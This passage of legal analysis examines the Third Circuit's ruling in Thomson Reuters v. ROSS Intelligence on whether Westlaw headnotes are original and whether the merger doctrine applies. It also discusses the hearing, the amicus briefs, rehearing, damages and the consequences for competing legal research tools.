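ROSS argued that no headnote is original, because an editor who accurately restates a judge's point in similar words adds nothing of his own. Davies reminded the appeal judges that ROSS had asked Bibas for summary judgment on all the headnotes and that Bibas had refused. Heather Meeker, a lawyer who specialises in copyright licensing, argued in an amicus brief supporting ROSS that headnotes fail the originality requirement because they lack "sufficient creative spark" (Meeker, 2025).

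This was an ambitious position. ROSS could have conceded that some headnotes were original and disputed the rest, but it defended a single rule for headnotes that repeat a judge's sentence and headnotes that condense a long paragraph. A win would have ended the copyright claim over headnotes without a dispute about each one, but the single rule also made every well-rewritten headnote evidence against ROSS.

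Thomson Reuters answered ROSS's general rule with the series of decisions that Laurie Oliver had described. Of these, the choice of facts and the wording best supported its argument, because a reader can see both in a single headnote.

Cendali said at the hearing that if everyone in the courtroom wrote a headnote for the same case, they would probably write different ones. She was discussing fair use, but the point matters more to originality. If the opinion determined the headnote, as Southco's code determined its part numbers, careful editors would all produce the same text. Variation alone doesn't prove creativity, though, because one editor may write "must" where another writes "shall". It is stronger evidence of creativity when editors disagree about what the reader needs to know.

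The Copyright Alliance (2025), a group that represents copyright owners, and Lexis, Westlaw's competitor, filed briefs supporting Thomson Reuters. Cendali cited the Lexis brief when she asked why a publisher would go on hiring and training editors if a rival could take their work for free. Protecting that investment is a reason for having copyright, but after *Feist* the investment cannot make a particular text original. Cendali accepted that hard work has no bearing on whether something is copyrightable, and asked the judges to consider West's investment under fair use instead.

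### The judges' questions at the hearing

The Third Circuit held a hearing on 11 June 2026. Originality takes up only a few pages of the transcript, which the court filed two weeks later (Third Circuit, 2026). In *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use*, Ritti and Whitford (2026) thought the judges' focus on fair use could mean that they would address it directly instead of deciding the appeal on "narrower copyrightability grounds". The court could decide on those narrower grounds only if it ruled for ROSS.

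Montgomery-Reeves raised originality while Davies was arguing about fair use. He had just told the judges that a headnote is "not poetry". She replied that "the bar for originality doesn't seem very high" and asked why reducing a full paragraph to a short note was not original. Davies pointed her to the *Seymour* headnote and said West had changed very little.

He also cited the verbatim headnotes as evidence about the others, saying that so many were verbatim because West instructs its editors to take out any creativity. But a verbatim headnote shows only what an editor does when the judge has written a sentence that works on its own, and the headnotes in Bibas's ruling were ones whose text differed from the opinion. An editor can also be creative while trying to be faithful to the opinion. Translators try to stay faithful to the original too, and copyright law has long protected translations.

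Bove agreed with Davies that a headnote doesn't show "some remarkable level of creativity", but he saw "things going on here that go beyond copying", even in the *Seymour* headnote, where the editor had mostly excerpted the judge's words. Davies's fallback was that if the judges found "some tiny bit of creativity", that low level should help ROSS under the second fair use factor, the nature of the copied work. The two positions are compatible, because a text may be just creative enough for copyright and its low creativity may still make fair use more likely.

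Later Bove asked Cendali whether a headnote is more like a tool than a piece of writing. He compared headnotes to the "declaring code" in *Google v. Oracle*, a 2021 Supreme Court case about software. Programmers use lines of declaring code to call up ready-made pieces of a program. Similarly, a Westlaw user clicks on a headnote to reach a passage of the opinion, which is in the public domain.

Cendali answered that declaring code was about as functional as code can be, whereas a headnote is "a literary work written by humans" who analyse the law and decide what to write. She added that the Supreme Court had found even the declaring code copyrightable, but the Court had only assumed that it was and decided the case on fair use. Her main answer was still good, because the link performs the function Bove described, and a numbered button could take the user to the same passage. The user reads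 the headnote to learn what the passage is about, and the editor had to compose that text.

### What made the evidence undisputed

An appeals court reviews summary judgment afresh, so the judges had to decide for themselves whether a reasonable jury could have found the headnotes unoriginal. In 2023, Judge Bibas had thought a jury could find them either original or unoriginal on much the same record.

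By 2026 few of the facts in that record were in dispute. The guidelines were in writing, and the judges could compare the headnotes with the opinions. ROSS's own expert had reported that the headnotes in the relevant batch differed significantly from the opinions. ROSS had also told the Third Circuit that no jury needed to decide originality. That statement did not oblige the judges to rule without a jury, since a company may think the facts clearly favour it and still want a trial if a judge reads them the other way. But it shows that the disagreement was over whether the editors' work was creative enough, not over what they had done.

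This second question is arguably also for a jury. The Second Circuit treated it as a question of fact in *Matthew Bender*. If reasonable people can disagree about whether the same edit is creative, agreement on the texts does not settle the question. This argument is strongest for a headnote that drops a few words from one sentence. But to find no creativity in a headnote that condenses a paragraph, a jury would have to ignore how little *Feist* requires.

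Several of the instructions that Montgomery-Reeves picks out from West's guidelines call for judgment, although she describes the guidelines as "precise", which might seem to help ROSS. A headnote must convey one of the "most important points" in the opinion. It must also state a point of law, not a fact or the court's reasoning, and judges do not label their sentences that way.

Even the instruction ROSS relied on most leaves room for rewriting, because a headnote that follows the court's language must still make sense without the opinion. The guidelines therefore explain why some headnotes are verbatim and others are rewritten.

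The use of ROSS's expert is easier to criticise. Barbara Frederiksen-Cross rated how similar the texts were, not how creative the differences were. An editor who removed six citations and replaced every name with "the plaintiff" or "the defendant" would make the text look quite different but add little that was new. West lost in New York over changes of roughly that kind. Frederiksen-Cross's ratings could therefore show that the headnotes were not copies, but a judge still had to read the headnotes, as Bibas had done, to see what the editors had contributed.

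Condensing a text is also different from tidying it. The Copyright Act lists abridgments and condensations as derivative works, although the copyright covers only what the new author adds. A headnote that reduces a long paragraph to one sentence is a very small example. This is a stronger argument for Thomson Reuters than the general point that editors exercise discretion.

A harder problem for the ruling is that the order against ROSS covers 2,243 headnotes. A single original headnote would refute ROSS's claim that none qualifies, but it would not show that all of them were original.

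Thomson Reuters relied on the presumption of validity that came with its registrations, which Cendali told the judges ROSS had failed to overcome. If so, Thomson Reuters did not have to prove that each headnote was creative, and ROSS could not defeat protection for the least creative ones with an argument about headnotes in general. But the presumption is a weak basis for judging a single headnote, because the registrations cover Westlaw's content as a whole and nobody at the Copyright Office could have examined millions of headnotes for originality. Some of the 2,243 may be no more creative than Bibas's invented example from *Feist*, and ROSS's all-or-nothing argument did little to help the judges separate them from the rest.

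### The argument that no one can own the law

Davies also drew on the government edicts doctrine at the hearing, saying that "trivial differences" should not be enough to take judges' opinions away from the public. But after conceding that ROSS could have written its questions from the same opinions, he went back to arguing that West's editors had written nothing original.

The doctrine added little to that argument. A headnote that only repeats the judge's words already can't be copyrighted because it isn't original, so the doctrine would give ROSS further help only if it also covered a private editor's new wording. The ruling that West's headnotes are copyrightable rules out that broader version.

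A more practical worry is that users won't always know whose words they are copying. A lawyer who finds a neat sentence at the top of a case on Westlaw may assume the judge wrote it. The lawyer has some protection, because the owner of a headnote nearly identical to the opinion will struggle to prove which text the lawyer copied.

Cendali had told the judges that they did not need to revisit whether headnotes are copyrightable, because the Supreme Court had already held in *Callaghan*, and again in the Georgia case, that they are. If that were enough, what West's editors had done would hardly matter. Montgomery-Reeves's conclusion in the introduction instead refers to the evidence about Thomson Reuters's materials, which is the better approach because *Callaghan* did not settle how much an editor has to add.

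### Reworded headnotes, verbatim headnotes and the sculptor

Bibas had said that all headnotes are original, including those that quote an opinion word for word, but he had ruled for Thomson Reuters only on headnotes that differed from the opinions. At the hearing, Montgomery-Reeves first asked Cendali which headnotes the court was supposed to consider. Cendali said the court did not need to go beyond those in Thomson Reuters's motion.

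Bove pointed out that Bibas had certified the question for all headnotes. Cendali agreed, but said the court did not have to follow the certification. When Restrepo asked whether the narrower approach would make sense, she said it would. She also said that Bibas, in writing about verbatim headnotes, meant only that ROSS had not overcome the presumption from registration, but his opinion went further than that. Thomson Reuters had good reason not to press the point, because it could win the appeal without defending the weakest part of Bibas's opinion.

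The order the Third Circuit affirmed covers only the 2,243 headnotes that differed from the opinions, so the court did not have to decide whether a headnote that copies an opinion verbatim is original.

The introduction's wording is broader, because it calls Thomson Reuters's "materials" copyrightable without dividing them into groups. "Materials" cannot mean everything Thomson Reuters registered, though, because the registration also covers the synopses at the beginning of opinions, which were not part of the order. Some summaries are broader than the introduction. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Third Circuit affirms copyright in Westlaw headnotes and rejects fair use defense* says the court affirmed that Westlaw headnotes are original works, with no exception for quotations. That is a fair short description of who won, but it does not imply that West now has a secure copyright in a judge's sentence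 that an editor merely copied.

The result does not by itself endorse Bibas's comparison of an editor to a sculptor, which nobody mentioned at the hearing. An appeals court can affirm an order for reasons different from the lower court's.

Bove came closest to the idea when he said the editor's contribution to the *Seymour* headnote lay "just in the excerpting", but that editor had combined parts of three sentences. His remark would support a copyright in a headnote that copies one complete sentence only if choosing the sentence were enough, and he did not say it was. In any case, his questions at the hearing were not a ruling.

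### Why the court left out the Key Number System

Bibas had also asked the Third Circuit whether the Key Number System is original, but the court did not answer. Montgomery-Reeves writes in a footnote that ROSS forfeited the issue because it "never challenged" the system's originality in any of its briefs. A party that fails to raise an argument in its briefs normally loses it for that appeal, because the other side would otherwise have no fair chance to respond.

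ROSS could have raised the originality of the Key Number System, which it had already contested in its arguments to Bibas. But Bibas had not found that ROSS infringed the system, so winning on this point would not have removed ROSS's liability for the 2,243 headnotes. That may be why ROSS used its limited space on the headnotes and fair use.

Bibas's finding that the system is original therefore still stands in the trial court, but the Third Circuit did not endorse it. The court left the finding in place because ROSS did not contest it, without deciding whether an index of legal topics is creative enough for copyright.

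## The Third Circuit's ruling on merger and the Authors Alliance's objection

ROSS argued merger as a fallback, in case the judges found that West's editors had been creative. The judges did find that the editors had been creative, and they also rejected the merger argument.

### How merger came before the court

Bibas had certified one question about originality and one about fair use to the Third Circuit, and neither mentions merger. In an interlocutory appeal, the court generally keeps to the certified questions, but ROSS could still raise merger because an earlier Third Circuit decision, which Montgomery-Reeves quotes, lets the court "consider any grounds justifying reversal". Merger was such a ground because, if the headnotes' wording had merged with the law they state, ROSS had copied nothing that copyright protects, and the order against it could not stand, however creative the editors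 had been.

The court affirmed that order, so it had to reject merger for all 2,243 headnotes the order covers. This follows on either view of the doctrine. If merger stops a copyright from existing, the court could not have accepted it and still called Thomson Reuters's materials copyrightable. If merger is a defence to infringement, accepting it would have defeated the finding that ROSS infringed.

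The outcome alone does not show how broadly the judges defined the idea in a headnote, or how many alternative wordings they thought were enough to avoid merger. A judge would affirm if she believed that editors can word a point of law in dozens of ways, but also if she suspected that the number was small and thought ROSS had failed to prove it. The difference matters to the next defendant, who could still prove merger with better evidence if the ruling rested only on ROSS's failure of proof.

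The Third Circuit's earlier decisions favoured Thomson Reuters. A published ruling by one panel binds later panels, so ROSS had to win under *Apple*, *Katzman* and *Silvertop*, in which the court looked for other practical ways to express the idea and never found merger. In the first paragraphs of her opinion, Montgomery-Reeves cites *Whelan v. Jaslow*, the dental laboratory case, for the general point that courts regularly apply established copyright principles to new technology. *Whelan* would also be a natural authority against merger, because Becker defined the program's idea so broadly that almost everything else counted as expression. That citation doesn't show that Montgomery-Reeves adopted his definition.

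### The Authors Alliance's objection

Hansen's article for the Authors Alliance is titled "The Court Gets Merger Wrong and Does a Disservice to Fair Use". A picture caption expresses the hope that the litigation will end with "only three judges getting merger doctrine spectacularly wrong". Bibas had also rejected the merger argument in 2025, so four judges have now rejected it.

The Authors Alliance had already criticised Bibas's treatment of merger two days after his February 2025 ruling. According to the list of filings on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, the group submitted an amicus brief for ROSS on 29 September 2025, exactly a year before the Third Circuit ruled. Ten amicus briefs supported ROSS and twelve supported Thomson Reuters.

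An authors' group has reason to oppose copyright in the work of West's editors, even though the editors also write for a living. People who write about law, science or history constantly restate rules and findings that others have already stated. Copyright in short, accurate statements would benefit these writers as owners, but it would also expose them to claims whenever they summarised something in a sentence. Merger limits that exposure. Without merger, the exposure would depend on how many ways there are to state a rule briefly and accurately, and the briefs disagreed about that.

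Hansen's hope now depends on other judges. ROSS has asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the appeal, and Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* quotes ROSS's argument that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question". Unlike a panel, the full court can overrule *Apple* and *Katzman*.

### The arguments for merger

ROSS argued that even where a headnote departs from the opinion, its words have merged with the law. According to Thomson Reuters, ROSS added that a competitor "would have difficulty" writing an alternative and that copyright would give West a monopoly in the law. ROSS cited *Satava v. Lowry*, a 2003 Ninth Circuit case about glass sculptures of jellyfish. The sculptor could not stop others from making lifelike glass jellyfish, because many of the features he claimed followed from the animal's natural form or from the use of glass. A headnote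 has to resemble the law much as the sculpture has to resemble the animal. But the Ninth Circuit left the sculptor a thin copyright against nearly identical copies. That would not have helped ROSS, because Bibas had found the memo questions very close to the headnotes.

The six developers of legal research tools who supported ROSS devoted three pages of their brief to merger. One of them was Free Law Project, a nonprofit that publishes court opinions online. In *Free Law Project and Legal Tech Innovators File Amicus Brief*, Frank (2025) explained that the nonprofit joined because the case would affect whether new research tools could compete fairly and make the law more accessible.

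The developers, writing as Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms, treated the idea in a headnote as a specific legal principle from a specific case. They conceded that English usually offers more than one way to say something, "especially if an author is willing to engage in verbal gymnastics". But they counted only the "reasonable, natural ways" of stating a principle concisely and faithfully, and thought that for many headnotes there were few. On their view, a copyright in one or two sentences would then amount to control of the principle itself.

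The Authors Alliance was right to leave out contrived ways of stating a rule, because a rival who can avoid infringement only by writing badly is not really free to state it. Its other restriction is more doubtful. It reasoned that West's editors cannot stray far from the judge's words because a headnote must be short and accurate. The editors' instructions matter a good deal for originality, which depends on what the editor contributed, but less for merger, which keeps ideas available to everyone else. Other writers don't have to stay within 800 characters or follow the court's language, so they can take two sentences or explain the rule with an example. If house rules could cause merger, a publisher might lose its copyright by giving its staff strict instructions, even though the law would be no harder for anyone else to describe.

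The developers could answer that brevity is more than West's house style, because any lawyer scanning search results wants short statements. That is true, and it gives a rival a practical reason to need a one-sentence version. But *Apple* is an obstacle, because Sloviter gave no weight in that case to Franklin's practical reason for copying.

The developers also argued that if there were many good ways to express a point of law, West would not default to copying or closely paraphrasing the opinion. They quoted a University of Florida guide that says headnote language "typically tracks" the court's. A simpler explanation is that lawyers trust the judge's own words and that copying a clear sentence is quick. The default shows that West prefers the judge's wording when it is usable, not that every other wording would be wrong. Mondaq's *Copying Westlaw Headnotes to Train AI Legal Search Competitor*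 contrasts Bibas's statement that there are many ways to express a point of law with his discussion of headnotes that repeat the judge verbatim. The two are consistent, because an editor may copy a sentence that she could easily have rewritten.

Their closest analogy was a recipe. The Seventh Circuit held in 1996 that copyright doesn't protect recipes consisting only of ingredients and directions for combining them. The comparison is imperfect, because section 102(b) expressly excludes procedures from copyright and a headnote doesn't tell anyone how to make something. It works best for the barest headnotes, where little besides grammar may be left once an editor has named the jurisdiction, the legal concept and the condition that triggers it.

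Meeker (2025), in *Brief of Heather Meeker as Amicus Curiae*, argued more broadly that each point of law in an opinion is a fact, "albeit a semantic rather than a numeric one", and that a short summary of a fact leaves little room for expression. A headnote exists to state a legal point as plainly as possible, so any creativity makes it less useful. She concluded that "the better crafted the headnote, the less expressive it is".

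Meeker's conclusion is true if "expressive" means personal or decorative, since a joke would make a headnote worse. But in copyright law, "expression" means any way of putting an idea, including a plain one, and an editor who explains a difficult rule clearly may have discarded several clumsier versions first. Her claim also implies that more skilled editors should write more similar headnotes on the same point. Drummond, the trial judge in *Callaghan*, expected two equally good lawyers to write different ones. This was only his impression, but Meeker offered no evidence of convergence either.

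She replaced Bibas's sculptor with someone who takes a core sample from the marble to measure its composition, which takes skill but no expression. The analogy fits finding the holding better than writing it down, because two editors who agree about what a court held can still describe it differently, while two people who analyse the same core should report the same percentages.

Meeker's point about accuracy is stronger. She warned that a headnote becomes inaccurate when it deviates from the court's language. As stated, this is too broad, but many legal words have technical meanings, and an everyday synonym can change a rule without the writer noticing. There are therefore fewer safe ways to reword a legal rule than an ordinary sentence. She also complained, fairly, that Bibas had rejected merger "with no analysis".

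### Thomson Reuters's answer

Thomson Reuters began with a strict definition of merger from a 2014 Federal Circuit decision in the software dispute between Oracle and Google, under which merger applies if an idea "can be expressed in only one way". ROSS would lose immediately on that test because every headnote in the order differs from the opinion. Each point can therefore be stated in at least two ways, the judge's and the editor's, provided both are accurate.

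But the Third Circuit's own rule, as Hardiman stated it in *Silvertop*, also covers ideas that can be expressed in only a few other ways, and two may well count as a few. Thomson Reuters therefore had to show that more alternatives were available. It cited *Kregos*, *Apple* and *Katzman*, and argued that an editor can word a headnote differently by adding other context or by including and excluding other concepts.

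As evidence, it cited West's manuals, which it said show several possible headnotes for the same passage, and an admission by an expert for ROSS that the number and content of headnotes can vary, as they do on Lexis. The manuals are the better evidence. Lexis's headnotes may differ from West's because its editors chose different points, which does not show that the same point can be worded in many ways. The public version of the brief redacts the manuals' examples, so the public cannot see how much the sample headnotes differ.

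The brief prints one headnote in full beside its source, a passage of more than 200 words on the difference between a cause of action and a right of action. Roughly, the cause of action is the wrong someone has suffered, and the right of action is the right to sue for it. The passage quotes an 1888 Virginia decision, then discusses another case about how soon an injured person's representative had to notify a city. The editor reduced this to one 43-word sentence stating when a cause of action arises, defining it as a breach of duty and contrasting it with the right to bring suit.

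Parts of the headnote help ROSS. It borrows ten consecutive words from the 1888 decision, "when that person first comes to a right to bring", and any editor would also need the two technical terms. But another editor could have conveyed the distinction very differently by writing, "A cause of action is the wrong itself; a right of action is the right to go to court over it." ROSS could object that this sentence omits the moment when a cause of action arises and so states a different idea. Whether the shorter sentence is an alternative depends on how much of the original headnote belongs to the idea.

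Thomson Reuters answered the charge of monopoly by arguing that its copyright covers only what its editors contributed, not the legal concepts. It also argued that infringement requires actual copying, so a lawyer who reads the opinion and happens to write the same sentence has not infringed. On this view, the public may quote the opinion or describe the law however it likes.

These are good answers for most users. But the right to write the same sentence independently is less secure than it sounds, because American lawyers commonly use Westlaw, and a court may infer copying, as Bibas did with LegalEase, when a writer had access to a headnote and produced something very similar. Someone accused of copying a lightly edited headnote can point to the judge's nearly identical sentence. That is harder when the headnote condenses several pages, because the opinion may contain no short statement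 of the rule. Such headnotes are the most clearly original, but if the rule is also narrow, a merger claim deserves the closest look.

Thomson Reuters also relied on history. The Supreme Court accepted a copyright in headnotes in *Callaghan*, and according to the brief, even a dissent in the Georgia case noted that "all agree" headnotes are protectable. In a 1986 case about page numbers, the owner of Lexis conceded that West's headnotes merited copyright, and the parties to a 1994 case in Georgia agreed that they did. This record makes it hard to argue that every headnote merges with the law, but it is little evidence about any particular headnote. A court has no reason to consider how many ways a headnote could be worded when the defendant has conceded the copyright, and the Supreme Court did not consider this in *Callaghan*.

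The American National Standards Institute, one of Thomson Reuters's supporters, emphasized that private editors write the headnotes. That point answers the argument based on the government edicts doctrine but not the one based on merger, because merger leaves wording unprotected no matter who wrote it.

### One Nevada rule in five wordings

The guide for LegalEase's drafters contains a headnote short enough to test these arguments on: "Under Nevada law, abandonment of property may be inferred from acts done." If this states the rule correctly, five other editors might have written the following.

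| Another wording | Effect on the rule |
|---|---|
| A Nevada court may conclude from an owner's conduct that he has abandoned his property. | Accurate, with a new sentence structure |
| An owner in Nevada can abandon property without ever saying so, if his conduct shows it. | Accurate, with a different emphasis |
| In Nevada, abandonment of property can be deduced from acts performed. | Accurate, but only swaps synonyms |
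| Under Nevada law, acts done raise a presumption that the owner has abandoned the property. | Changes the law |
| Under Nevada law, abandonment of property may be inferred from disuse. | Changes the law |

The version with "presumption" is wrong, though the change looks harmless. A jury may refuse to draw an inference, but a presumption normally binds the jury unless the other side produces evidence against it. This is the kind of mistake Meeker had in mind. The version with "disuse" is wrong because leaving something alone is not an act. An owner who stores a boat for ten years has not used it, but under the headnote that is no reason to think he has abandoned it.

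The two freely reworded versions show that Meeker was wrong to equate new language with inaccuracy. Both also mention an owner, whom the headnote leaves out, a small example of the added context that Thomson Reuters described. The version about an owner who never says so emphasizes that a court does not need an express statement, and a strict reader could still object that this is a consequence of the rule and not the rule itself.

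The synonym version makes four changes: "in Nevada" for "under Nevada law", "can" for "may", "deduced" for "inferred" and "performed" for "done". An editor who makes or skips each change can produce 16 sentences, including the original. It would be absurd to conclude that the rule has 16 expressions. If West owned one of those sentences, a court might well hold that most of the others were copies of it.

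An alternative expression counts against merger only if a rival may use it without infringing. The costume maker's concession in *Silvertop* that other banana costumes did not infringe was therefore useful evidence. Similarly, if a publisher claims that its copyright in a headnote covers every close paraphrase, rivals have far fewer ways to state the law than if it claims only nearly identical copies, and merger becomes more plausible.

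The narrower claim would probably have been enough for Thomson Reuters. Even a thin copyright could cover a memo question as close to its headnote as the one in the guide's Nevada example. So ROSS needed merger to remove protection altogether, as it did in *Morrissey*, rather than merely narrow it.

### How the definition of the idea affects the result

The idea in the Nevada headnote could be defined as the rule, with its exact legal force, in one short sentence close to the court's language. This is roughly how the developers described what a headnote has to convey. Under that definition, the table contains two useful alternatives, one of them arguable, and a set of synonyms. A patient editor could add a few more, but Aldrich might have called the total "a mere handful" and refused protection.

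If the idea is instead the Nevada rule in whatever form a writer chooses, there are more ways to express it. A writer could state the rule in two sentences, contrast it with the rule for lost property, or describe an owner who tows a boat to a dump and removes the registration plates. Sloviter's approach in *Katzman* suggests defining the idea this way, but it is only partly useful here because a headnote has to report one particular rule, which gives a writer fewer choices than a topic such as square roots.

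A still broader definition would make the idea the editor's view of what is worth noting in the opinion. The guide's illustration shows how much choice that involves. Beside the abandonment headnote is headnote 13, which concerns jury instructions on lost profits and punitive damages in a lawsuit over the destruction of a replica Spanish galleon built from a school bus. An editor interested in that issue would have written about it instead of abandonment.

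The broadest definition is the least convincing for merger, although it may help show that the editor was creative. A rival who wants to state Nevada's rule on abandonment isn't helped by West's option to write about punitive damages instead. The narrowest definition errs the other way by treating West's format as part of the law. A test that better fits the purpose of merger is whether others can still state the same rule accurately and in a useful form. Under that test, most headnotes that condense a paragraph would probably keep their copyright, but a bare headnote of ten or twelve words might not.

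The developers wanted a narrow description in their fair use argument as well. They complained that Bibas had described ROSS's purpose "at too high a level of abstraction" when he said that ROSS and West both helped people with legal research. At that level, they argued, a competitor's use would almost never have a new purpose. They also drew on the Supreme Court's decision in *Google v. Oracle* to argue that the headnotes, even if copyrightable, were "inherently bound together with uncopyrightable ideas", so Bibas should have given more weight to the second fair use factor, which he had decided in ROSS's favour. A court that rejects merger can still consider under that factor how closely the words are tied to the law. The Third Circuit, however, rejected ROSS's fair use defence too.

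To win on merger, ROSS had to persuade the court that the idea was the specific point of law, and then show that there were few accurate, natural alternatives to West's wording. West's instructions could not show the second point for thousands of headnotes at once, because some rules have only one sensible wording and others have many. ROSS could have made a more convincing case by trying rewordings like the five above for a sample of the disputed headnotes and having lawyers explain which ones changed the law. It would also have had to explain why it could not use the accurate ones.

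Thomson Reuters needed to establish that competitors could restate each rule without copying West's sentence, and showing that Lexis had chosen different points was not enough. Pairs of headnotes on the same point, written by different editors from the same passage, would have been much better evidence, especially if Thomson Reuters had also conceded that neither infringed the other. Samuelson's finding that most courts place the burden on the copyright owner makes such evidence more important. On summary judgment, the evidence also had to be clear enough that no reasonable jury could find merger for any of the 2,243 headnotes. That is easy to accept for a headnote that draws together several parts of a long passage, but much harder for one as short as the Nevada example.

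## What the ruling binds, and its effect on publishers and competitors

The Third Circuit's precedential opinions bind federal trial judges in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, as well as its own later panels. None of these judges can now reject a publisher's claim on the ground that headnotes as a class are unoriginal or inseparable from the law. Courts elsewhere may adopt the ruling or disregard it. State courts will rarely face the question, because Congress gave federal courts exclusive jurisdiction over copyright cases.

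The ruling will affect more companies than the size of the Third Circuit's territory suggests. A copyright owner may sue a company in the state where that company is incorporated, and a large share of American companies are incorporated in Delaware. West can therefore sue many future rivals there, where the decision binds federal judges. A rival that expects a lawsuit might file first in another circuit and ask for a declaration that it has not infringed, as HyperLaw did in New York.

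The holding that binds judges in the Third Circuit is narrower than "headnotes are copyrightable." Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* that the panel expressly left open whether a headnote that copies the court's words verbatim would qualify, because none of the 2,243 headnotes at issue did so. By his account, the panel found originality in the editors' choice of legal points and wording. An editor who copies a sentence chooses only the legal point, so a trial judge could still rule either way on a verbatim headnote.

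No other federal appeals court appears to have held that a private publisher's headnotes lack copyright. Headnotes were not at issue in the Second Circuit's *Matthew Bender* decision, and in the Eighth Circuit's 1986 case about page numbers, the owner of Lexis conceded that headnotes were copyrightable. The Second Circuit, however, treats creativity as a question of fact, so a New York judge might ask a jury to decide whether the same headnotes are original, which the Third Circuit decided without a trial.

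### The petition for rehearing and the Supreme Court

ROSS said within days of losing that it would ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026), which relays a statement on another website. On 7 October, ROSS asked the Third Circuit to extend the deadline for requesting rehearing by the full court from 13 October to 3 November. Thomson Reuters did not object, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026). Law360 reported the rehearing petition on 5 November.

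Law360's summary describes the petition as an attack on the fair use ruling and does not mention originality or merger. ROSS's complaint that the panel kept asking the wrong question is broad enough to cover those issues. But in its request for more time, ROSS also stressed that no appeals court had previously decided whether training AI on copyrighted works is fair use.

That emphasis suits the rules for rehearing, because a full court normally rehears a case only to resolve a conflict with earlier decisions or to decide a question of exceptional importance. Fair use in AI training is easier to present as exceptionally important than the wording of headnotes. Originality is the weakest ground for rehearing, since the panel applied *Feist* to undisputed texts. Merger is somewhat stronger, because ROSS could argue that neither *Apple* nor *Katzman* suits a text meant only to restate one rule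 accurately.

A majority of the court's active judges must vote for rehearing. Bibas sits on the Third Circuit but can't take part, because a federal statute bars judges from hearing appeals in cases they tried. Thomson Reuters may not file a response unless the court asks for one, which it ordinarily does before granting a petition. Such a request would show some interest among the judges, though courts often ask for a response and then deny the petition. When the court agrees to rehear a case, it normally vacates the panel's opinion, which is then no longer binding.

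If the court refuses, ROSS has 90 days from the refusal to petition the Supreme Court, where four justices must vote to hear the case. The justices look above all for conflicts between appeals courts, and there seems to be none on headnotes. They are also often reluctant to take a case that is unfinished in the trial court. They could agree to hear only the fair use question, as one of national importance. A win for ROSS on fair use would end its liability for the 2,243 headnotes but would probably leave the originality ruling in force within the Third Circuit.

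### What happens back in Delaware

The case returns to Bibas when the Third Circuit issues its mandate, the formal order that ends the appeal. The court normally does this a week after refusing rehearing, unless ROSS persuades it to wait for the Supreme Court. Bibas would then have to schedule the trial he postponed in 2025. He would also have to deal with the claims his February ruling left unresolved and with more than 19,000 other headnotes that Thomson Reuters accuses ROSS of infringing, which the order does not cover. ROSS could ask him to reconsider his statement that even verbatim headnotes are original, since the panel declined to endorse it.

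The parties would also have to argue about damages. A copyright owner who registered in time may claim statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. If each of the 2,243 headnotes is a separate work with a valid copyright, the total without wilfulness would be between about $1.7 million and $67 million. But the Copyright Act treats all the parts of a compilation as one work for this purpose, and Thomson Reuters registered Westlaw's content as a compilation, so the maximum without wilfulness might be $30,000 for each registered compilation.

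Brinsa reports that the appeal panel called each headnote a complete work in itself, which gives Thomson Reuters some help on damages. But the panel was considering how much ROSS had taken, a fair use issue, so the remark does not settle how the damages rule applies. Some courts count each part of a compilation separately if it has its own economic value. Under that test, the parties would dispute whether anyone would pay for a single headnote. Collecting damages may be harder than winning them, because ROSS closed its platform in 2021.

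### How close an independent summary can come

A competitor may read an opinion and write its own note on the same point of law, but it may not copy West's wording. This rule is easy to apply when the two notes look different, but two editors working independently can shorten the same sentence to the same words.

Suppose a judge writes, "We have long held that a landlord who, knowing of a tenant's breach, nevertheless accepts rent waives the right to evict the tenant for that breach." A publisher's headnote might read, "A landlord who accepts rent knowing of a tenant's breach waives the right to evict the tenant for that breach." A rival's editor who has never seen that headnote could easily write the same sentence, since both editors would drop the opening phrase and "nevertheless" and want the rest to read more smoothly. The rival has not infringed, because its editor did not copy the headnote,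 just as each of O'Connor's two poets would own the identical poem.

Copying is hard to prove. Words that both notes share with the opinion are no evidence of it, so a court has to look at what the notes share with each other but not with the opinion. In the landlord example, that is only a few cuts and one change of order. Suppose the publisher's editor had instead written that a landlord "forfeits" the right by taking "even a single month's rent", using a detail from four pages earlier in the opinion. A rival note with the same verb and the same detail would then be some evidence of copying. One match like that could still be chance, but several hundred could not.

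Before the ruling, Anna Chauvet, a copyright lawyer at the firm Finnegan, expected that protection for the headnotes might be thin even if ROSS lost on copyrightability, because "there are only so many ways to explain a legal doctrine accurately". Other works, including the Bulk Memos, could then closely resemble a headnote without infringing it. Bibas found the wording of 2,243 memo questions too close to the headnotes to excuse, so she was too hopeful about those. Her point is much stronger for a competitor who writes from the court's opinion and whose note differs from West's by more than a word or two.

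A competitor can therefore reduce its risk by giving its editors only the opinions, keeping their drafts, and forbidding them to check a note against Westlaw before publishing it. The last precaution matters because courts treat unconscious copying as copying, so an editor who has read West's headnote can't safely rely on having forgotten it. Competitors can't study the infringing examples to see where Bibas drew the line, since he put them in a sealed appendix.

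Contracts can restrict a competitor even where copyright does not. A Westlaw subscriber may have agreed not to use the service to build a rival product, and that agreement can apply whether or not a headnote is original. According to Brinsa, the panel described in a footnote how ROSS tried to enter Westlaw with the credentials of a law firm that had invested in ROSS, after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms.

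Software can now draft short notes directly from opinions, which makes independent summaries much cheaper to produce than they were when ROSS hired LegalEase. But the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held in 2025 that a copyrighted work needs a human author, so a company that publishes unedited machine summaries could not use copyright to stop others from copying them. The same would be true of any West headnote written entirely by a machine.

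### What changes for free-law projects and search companies

Projects that publish only opinions can continue as before. Harvard's Caselaw Access Project, which scanned the country's published court reports, had already left out headnotes that were still in copyright. Headnotes that West published before 1931 are in the public domain, so anyone may reprint them or train a search engine on them. They are of limited use for current law, although many old rules of property and contract have changed little.

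Frank, writing for Free Law Project before the ruling, warned that a broad copyright would block start-ups and nonprofits from building new research tools and would make legal information "more expensive and less available", especially to the people who need it most. Whether it would block them depends on how many headnotes a developer needs and what it would cost to replace them.

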